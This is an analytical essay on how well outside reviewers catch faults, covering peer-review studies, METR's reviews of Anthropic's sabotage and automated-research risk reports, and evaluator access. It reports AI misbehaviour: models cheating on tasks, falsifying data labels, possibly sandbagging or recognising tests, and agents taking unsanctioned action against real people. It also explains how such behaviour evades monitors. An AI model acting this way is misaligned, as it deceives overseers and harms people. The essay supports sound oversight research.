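Editors have tested several ways to improve their reviewers' work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials from 12 journals. Only two used manuscripts with errors deliberately added. The other 20 used ordinary submissions, which is more realistic, but nobody knew how many errors those papers contained. Most of the results below are therefore about the quality of reviews or of the finished papers rather than error detection.

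In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), an American medical journal sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers and removed the authors' names from one copy. Reviews of the anonymous copies scored 3.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.1 for the others. Two larger trials later found no benefit from hiding names, according to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*. Godlee and colleagues varied both whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. Reviewers found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 errors across the combinations, and chance could easily explain the differences.

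Blinding may have affected the verdict. Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no effect. The result on signatures is more useful here, because a reviewer of an AI company always knows whose work it is. That result gives no reason to think that naming the reviewers would make them notice more errors.

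Short training helped reviewers find more errors for a while. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a home-study package or no training. On the paper they received two to three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, about a third of the total, while the untrained group found 2.13, or 24%. About six months after the training, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on recommendations lasted longer, with 91% of the home-study group recommending rejection of the third paper, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

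Adding a specialist had a clearer effect. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo and colleagues added an expert in research methods to the review panel for some papers, and for some they suggested that reviewers use a checklist of the details that type of study should report. Assessors who did not know how each paper had been reviewed then judged the results. The papers improved when a methods expert had taken part. The checklist made no significant difference, but Cobo and colleagues had not asked reviewers to return it completed, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had used it properly.

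Later work on checklists has been only slightly more encouraging. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes another trial, in which an extra review based on reporting guidelines may have led to small improvements. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to consult a checklist probably do little or nothing to make papers report their methods and results more completely.

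A checklist may work better when the reviewer has to answer every item on it. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers received some training and then used an online form to judge reports of randomised trials on nine points. Eight came from CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting such trials. The ninth was whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome, for example by promoting a measure that happened to give a better result. The early-career reviewers classified an average of 6.39 of the nine points correctly, as judged by two experts, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process.

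This is the closest the research on journals comes to a control inspection, and it suggests that people with little experience can outdo the normal process on the points they are told to check. The comparison does not separate the effect of the form from that of the training, or from that of the narrower task, since ordinary reviewers had to consider the whole paper. The 6.39 also includes points that reviewers correctly marked as adequate, so it can't be compared with the detection rates for planted errors. The form covers only reporting, so a paper that fully describes a badly designed trial can still score nine out of nine.

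### What a second or third reviewer adds

The obvious remedy for a low detection rate is more reviewers. Let d be the probability that one reviewer notices a given error, so that 1 − d is the probability that the reviewer misses it. If n reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, and the probability that at least one of them catches it is:

1 − (1 − d)^n

The table applies this to 25%, which Godlee and colleagues measured; 30%, roughly the average over the three *BMJ* papers; and 33%, the best of the three.

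| Independent reviewers | d = 0.25 | d = 0.30 | d = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% | 55% |
| 3 | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 83% | 86% |

These figures are too high, because the formula treats every error as equally easy to see. If a reviewer has a 55% chance of noticing each error in one half and a 5% chance of noticing each error in the other half, the average is still 30%. But two reviewers would then catch 45% of the errors instead of 51%, and three would catch 53% instead of 66%. Even ten reviewers would catch only 70%, where the formula gives 97%, because the extra reviewers mostly find the easy errors again.

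*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* provides evidence of this pattern. Three scientists each read the same 100 clinical trial reports and looked for discrepancies, meaning statements or figures that cannot all be true. A senior scientist then checked the reports too. Together, the four found 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 (62%) were noticed by only one of the three readers, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. The senior scientist found the other 33.

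One reader found 46% of the 479 discrepancies on average, two would have found 72% between them, and all three together found 93%. However, the readers' successes were not independent. When one reader had found a discrepancy, a particular colleague had also found it in 43% of cases. When two readers had found it, the third had too in 73% of cases. Under the formula, those two percentages would be the same. Differences in skill between the readers would not explain the gap, because they would make the second percentage lower than the first. Some discrepancies were much easier to see than others, and all four scientists may have missed an unknown number.

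Reviewers can also share a bias. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial in which Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers of the positive version noticed fewer errors, scored the identical methods higher and were more likely to recommend publication. A second reviewer who shares this bias is a poor check on the first. In a safety review, reviewers who hope to find that a model is safe to release may likewise be less careful in checking evidence that it is.

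This makes adding a reviewer with a different background more useful than adding another of the same kind, which is consistent with the gain Cobo and colleagues got from a methods expert. A review of an AI developer might pair a machine learning specialist with someone who has investigated industrial accidents or broken into computer networks for a living.

The verdict also depends on who reviews the paper. Among the untrained *BMJ* reviewers, 76% favoured rejecting the second paper, so two of them picked at random would disagree about rejection 36% of the time, even though researchers had deliberately added serious errors to it. In the group given the home-study package, 92% favoured rejection, so two reviewers would disagree 15% of the time.

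NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how far committees smooth out such differences between reviewers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the chairs of the 2014 conference had two committees separately judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, and divided the senior researchers who oversaw them by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers, so these were group verdicts. In 2021 the conference repeated a variant of the experiment with a tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces the email in which the chairs told authors to answer the two sets of reviewers independently and to keep the experiment confidential. Because both committees judged the same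 papers, any difference in their decisions has to come from the reviewers and their discussions.

When the two committees disagreed about a paper in 2014, the organisers accepted it. That is reasonable for a conference, where accepting a weak paper does little harm and an unlucky rejection can set a young researcher back a year. A safety review needs the opposite rule, because a serious fault that one team finds in a safeguard is still there if another team finds nothing. A developer that commissioned two reviews and published only the more favourable one would in effect be applying the 2014 rule.

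### How far the figures carry over to AI developers

Journal reviewers read a manuscript and seldom see the raw data. In the planted-error studies, the manuscript was enough to find the errors, because the researchers had put them into the text. The 25% to 33% detection rate therefore applies to faults visible in the text, and does not cover safeguards that a developer has described but not implemented.

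Someone who reviews an AI company, however, can sometimes see much more than a document. If a passage is vague, a reviewer with access to logs, code and staff can ask the engineer who wrote it what happened, then check the answer. Journal reviewers cannot do this. They also tend to spend limited time on a paper, and the three scientists who searched for discrepancies spent a median of 23 minutes on each report. A team that works inside a company for several weeks should find a larger share of the problems, although it also has far more material to review.

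Medical reviewers have a settled standard for what a sound randomised trial looks like, yet many of them overlooked biased randomisation. Reviewers of frontier AI mostly lack such a standard, so some faults in a safety argument may be harder for them to recognise, even when they read the relevant page carefully.

Scientific peer review and safety reviews of AI developers probably differ most in the incentives of the party under review. Medical researchers want their papers published but rarely have billions of dollars at stake. An AI developer may have that much money depending on a release date, as well as lawyers, a communications department and some say over who carries out the review and what they may publish. The researchers who planted errors in the *BMJ* papers were not trying to keep reviewers from finding them. A company that wants to hide a weakness can steer reviewers away from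 it, and experiments with medical manuscripts don't measure how often that would work.

Some of these differences would raise the share of errors found and others would lower it, so 30% is at best a rough starting point for a broad review of an AI company. A developer could get a better figure by using the *BMJ*'s method: agree with a third party to plant a few known faults in a copy of a risk report, or in a test version of a safeguard, and then count how many the reviewers find.

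## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, written between October 2025 and November 2026, are the best documented broad reviews of an AI developer. METR published each objection separately, graded most by severity and described its methods. It is unknown what share of problems METR detects, but it recorded how several were discovered, and in a later review it caught a mistake that it had repeated in an earlier one.

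Anthropic's first risk report, from October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) described the work as practice for the arguments its safety framework would require for more capable models, and said it knew of no other frontier developer that had produced a complete case like it.

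Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly, tamper with its successors' training data or distort decisions inside a government. Anthropic made three claims that counted against all nine. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes; that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

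### The October 2025 review

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of the risk report. The draft marked the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold and the text that would replace them. METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached an autonomy threshold in the company's safety framework. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of the model.

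Anthropic had chosen or written most of this material, and METR needed some way to learn about facts that nobody had thought to put in it. It sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which is a list of assumptions that the reviewer's judgement depends on. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The main assumptions were these:

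- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured ability at autonomous work or AI research.
- The model had no surprising features, unknown to METR, that would substantially change how dangerous it could be.
- The model did not do enough hidden computation between one visible word and the next to reason about complex matters there.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, would be misleading. In particular, training had not directly rewarded the chain of thought for looking good to humans or penalised it for mentioning bad behaviour.
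- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose or try to distort test results at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason to distrust the model's test results, and had not kept back any other information that researchers would consider essential.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally, and included the raw chain of thought instead of a summary.

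METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Outsiders can therefore see some of what the review covered, but not what METR learned from the answers.

After reading the draft and the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including evidence that Anthropic's automated monitors were accurate and an account of a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. Anthropic supplied evidence on both. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided against it because the collection did not closely match what Anthropic was monitoring for. METR also asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in "effective compute" from one model to the next. Effective compute is an estimate of the computation needed to reach the same performance with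 a fixed set of algorithms. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety framework.

The remaining request, about the chain of thought, led to a correction. Anthropic had initially indicated on the checklist that training had put only negligible pressure on this written reasoning. Staff read the chain of thought for signs that the model has bad intentions, and those signs may be less reliable if training has shaped what the model writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and attributed the error to internal miscommunication that had become clear only through METR's questions.

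The error came to light because METR asked for a definite statement and then for the evidence behind it. Reading the draft more carefully would hardly have revealed it, since the people who wrote the draft had been misinformed too. The review was broad, but its most consequential correction came from the part that most resembled a control inspection.

METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. METR had managed to interview only one person when it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

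### Grades, redactions and the right to read first

METR graded each objection by its effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim, though METR did not think it affected the conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one had 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic settled more issues than the drop in these totals suggests, because some issues in the published review were new. It settled some by revising the report and others by explaining things to METR in conversation or in writing. The October review gives only totals for the earlier version, so outsiders can't tell what most of the settled issues were.

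The remaining issues were serious enough to matter for later models. METR thought Opus 4 could have misaligned goals that did not show up in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic was therefore too confident in what reading that reasoning would reveal. METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the possibility that a model had recognised tests and distorted the results. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. That difficulty may depend heavily on the company's own precautions.

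METR nevertheless agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed and mostly agreed with the other two. It accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. Those are reasonable grounds for judging Opus 4, but they weaken as models become more capable.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their nature and extent, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to its disagreements. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR judged the redactions small, justified and accurately marked in the public text. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added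 a description of the kind of evidence it had withheld about differences between its models.

The few redactions that mattered to METR's assessment covered the effective compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold this information. The public therefore had to rely on METR's assessment of the compute estimates without seeing them, and METR, which had not been able to verify them, had to rely on Anthropic for their accuracy.

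A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's work before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the purpose was to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, and METR reported that the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. Outsiders have to rely on METR's account of this, and an informal understanding would have given METR little protection in a serious dispute with Anthropic.

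### What METR took on trust

When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. The corrected statement about training is encouraging evidence about honest mistakes, because Anthropic looked into the question and reported an inconvenient answer. A company that wanted to hide the same fact could have repeated its first answer, and METR would then have had to find the truth in documents supplied by the company or hear it from an employee.

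One interview offers little protection against that. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of the employees familiar with the subject know an answer is false, and that all of them would say so in an interview. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would reveal the problem 20% of the time, and interviewing 15 would reveal it 96% of the time. These assumptions are generous, because people who volunteer in response to a company-wide message are not a random sample and may be reluctant to contradict their employer.

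METR also distinguished its review from an assessment in which an outside body builds its own case for how risky a model is. Here, Anthropic set out the evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. METR could object to anything in Anthropic's list of nine routes to catastrophe, and it examined whether low risk on all nine implied low risk overall. But because it was reviewing Anthropic's case, it did not start by working out for itself what could go wrong at Anthropic. It called for outsiders to do that kind of assessment as well, choosing the dangers and methods themselves.

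Donors fund METR's work, and it does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So METR has no fee to lose by writing a harsh review, unlike the audit firms that hoped their peers would hire them again. METR does accept access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure model use, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It still needs AI companies to give it access, and in these reviews Anthropic decided what to share.

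### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic shared a new sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR reviewed the revision too. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that readers use the review of the 11 February version, since it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. This is good practice because outsiders can learn from the first review how well the company argues before anyone corrects it, and can compare the two reviews to see what the reviewer contributed.

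In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR raised two main objections. It thought that Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals were weaker evidence than the company claimed, because Opus 4.6 might recognise them as tests and because other people had seen misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR had seen some of this misbehaviour itself. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR cautioned that it had not used the same infrastructure or checks for both models.

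METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic reported that they changed their minds after it followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It also doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and recommended tests that could set an upper limit.

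The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers the 3 March version and lists six significant issues and nine minor ones, down from eight and 15 in the first review. Anthropic's revised report had resolved METR's criticisms that it focused too narrowly on one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals and did not make clear what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept both of its main objections, as well as its request that Anthropic restore the 2025 report's assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards.

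METR fully agreed with 10 of the 15 claims it assessed in the revised report, a smaller share than in October. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

The February report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR pointed out that one of the first four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that some information from one passage could have been published with little harm.

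Outsiders could not see the redacted text or Anthropic's private correspondence with METR. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the information from this correspondence in its report, though some of it changed METR's findings. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those. Based on this and other details, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. It also withdrew three minor issues in the February review because of private explanations, and marked each as resolved in that way. In one case, METR wrote that Anthropic had explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, but did not give the explanation.

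Private answers can also make a reviewer more worried. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than reported. As a result, METR was slightly less concerned about the ability being tested, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

During this pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's entire review, but did not. It asked for one change, and METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. METR disclosed the change and Anthropic's veto power, and said it wanted future publication review to cover only redactions.

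A veto matters to outsiders even if it is never used, because they see only the reviews that the company has let through. If Anthropic would have blocked a sufficiently damaging review, the published ones would be a favourable selection. METR's one safeguard was that Anthropic had allowed it to state publicly, at any time during the process, that it was reviewing the report. If METR announced a review that never appeared, people could at least ask why.

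METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. It is sensible for METR to use this evidence, but outsiders have it too, so a reader who has already taken it into account should not count it again when she reads METR's verdict. Such evidence is also unavailable before a model's release, or for a model that a company runs only in-house.

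### The May 2026 review of one section

Anthropic also published a general risk report in February 2026. METR reviewed one section, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI systems that do research without people could speed up progress in AI or other dangerous fields. METR began the review on 6 March and published it in May, again in two versions.

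In its summary of the original version, METR (2026) was harsher than in the earlier reviews. It did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion given only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

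Most of the criticism was about the survey of 16 employees, on which Anthropic again relied. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer available was that the model was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even unanimous agreement on that answer could not have shown that the risk was very low.

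The wording may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety framework, and the table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. METR also doubted the method because its own randomised trials of AI tools had shown that software developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

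METR then found that Anthropic had miscounted. Of the five employees Anthropic had contacted, one had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR thought the company should not have written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

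METR had missed this in its reviews of the sabotage report, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had also graded its specific complaint about the survey result as minor. In May it graded three complaints about the survey as significant, including the miscount. The survey mattered more to the section on automated research than to the sabotage report, so the higher grades do not by themselves mean METR had become stricter.

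The smaller scope probably helped METR catch the error. METR had only one argument to examine, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, some internal monitoring results and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. But METR was also reviewing the survey for the second time, and had seven weeks instead of three. Any of these differences might explain why it found more.

METR also found gaps in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI systems that did all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields, so it could serve as an early warning for them. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument. It did not investigate the assumption deeply, because it lacked expertise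 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The updated version leaves out two issues, the miscount and a missing word. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic omitted "modest" when it reported the result. METR removed both issues because it expected Anthropic to correct them, though Anthropic had not yet done so when METR finished writing.

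| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| From first documents to final draft | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Issues in the earlier version | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues in the later version | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
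| Changes through publication review | None | One minor issue reworded | None |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |

The number of issues METR found is a poor measure of each report's quality. The May review lists the fewest because METR looked at only one section, yet it contains the most damaging judgement. The lack of critical issues in all three reviews can also mislead, because an issue is critical only if it threatens the conclusion. METR already believed the conclusion of the section on automated research because of outside evidence. It wrote that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A reader who looked only for critical issues would miss METR's finding that Anthropic had failed to prove its case.

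The smaller scope meant that METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a failure in that area, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company uses automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. METR was working on its review during the last weeks of that period.

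A review of the biological weapons section might not have found this failure either, because METR criticised arguments and asked about the evidence for them. Finding it would have required someone to check whether the filters were running for each group of users, as a control inspector might.

### What Anthropic changed and disputed

In response to the 2025 reviews by METR and an internal Anthropic team, Anthropic wrote that it had substantially revised its account of how sabotage might happen. It also changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The team behind the report largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. It thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

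The changes to training are the clearest sign that a METR review affected how Anthropic builds its models. Most of the other recorded changes were to what Anthropic wrote. A clearer argument is useful to outsiders, and working it out may lead a company to notice a danger, but it does not make an existing model safer. In October 2025, METR graded as significant the objection that a model might recognize Anthropic's tests as tests. That objection was still significant in both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report.

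### The November 2026 reviews

METR returned to automated research in the autumn, with much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

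This time METR criticised Anthropic's case and also made its own estimate of how fast the company's models were improving. This was closer to the independent assessment METR had called for a year earlier, though it covered only one question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

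METR had the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the report of August 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a more serious disagreement than in the earlier reviews. Anthropic's policy ties some outside reviews to its thresholds for automated AI research, so a dispute about whether a model has crossed one can affect how much outside scrutiny the company has committed to.

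METR could compare the public August report with a private version. The public one stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of two" is literally true of 1.97, but it would mislead most readers. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Someone with only the public report would have had little chance of discovering this.

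Outsiders learned METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

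Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up, worsening the risks that concern METR. The argument has some force, since describing what speeds up AI research can help others do the same. But Anthropic decides what is too dangerous to publish and also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell whether it made a particular deletion for safety or commercial reasons.

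McCandlish added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than its formal review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The terms of publication had changed since the spring. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams and agreed to let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish said that placing evaluators inside the company was separate from the work behind the November reports. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis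 of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against its safety framework.

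## Testing a model from outside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports dealt mainly with evidence that Anthropic had gathered itself. In an outside evaluation, the evaluator produces new evidence by running its own tasks on the model. A company can leave an awkward internal result out of a report, but it can't withhold an outside evaluator's result if the evaluator is free to publish. Evaluators still depend on the company for access, though, and what they miss depends on which kinds of access they lack.

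### What the evaluator needs

Companies usually sell a model together with filters that block dangerous requests. If the public product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may be incapable of one, or the filters may have blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model or gets round the filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore ran a set of cyber tests with the developers' filters switched off and with open internet access, which a capable human attacker would also have. Testing this way is risky, and AISI described both settings as central to a 2026 incident in which the agents it was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

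Reviewers with too little time are likely to miss rare behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in September 2026. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With time for only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the falsification at least once.

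A tester who can't read a model's full reasoning can see that the model did badly but often can't tell why. For example, OpenAI says that a model deliberately underperforming in safety research may look just like a less able model from its actions. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparisons that depended on reasoning.

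An evaluator who uses a model clumsily will also underestimate what it can do. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model run code and use tools, and on how much computing power the evaluator allows for each task. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. The developer normally knows best how to get good results from its model, so evaluators want its advice.

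An evaluator can't learn some facts about a model by running it, however long the testing lasts. In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". An evaluator can't observe what a company rewarded during training and has to ask the company, for instance with an assurance checklist like the one METR sent Anthropic.

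### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

By these standards METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it still could not produce a figure it trusted (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its own harness, and written answers to questions about key claims.

The figure it wanted was the model's 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

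p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

People often misread this number, as one of the method's main developers explained in a January post for METR (2026). The horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. A user also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. The number applies mainly to software and research tasks. For computer tasks that depend on reading a screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100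 times shorter.

The measurement was imprecise even before cheating became a serious problem. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate also depends on how METR times people. It timed skilled professionals, though top engineers would be faster, and excluded failed attempts. When several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times; an ordinary average would have been about 25% longer. The author considered these choices reasonable but accepted that others could shift the result by more than a quarter.

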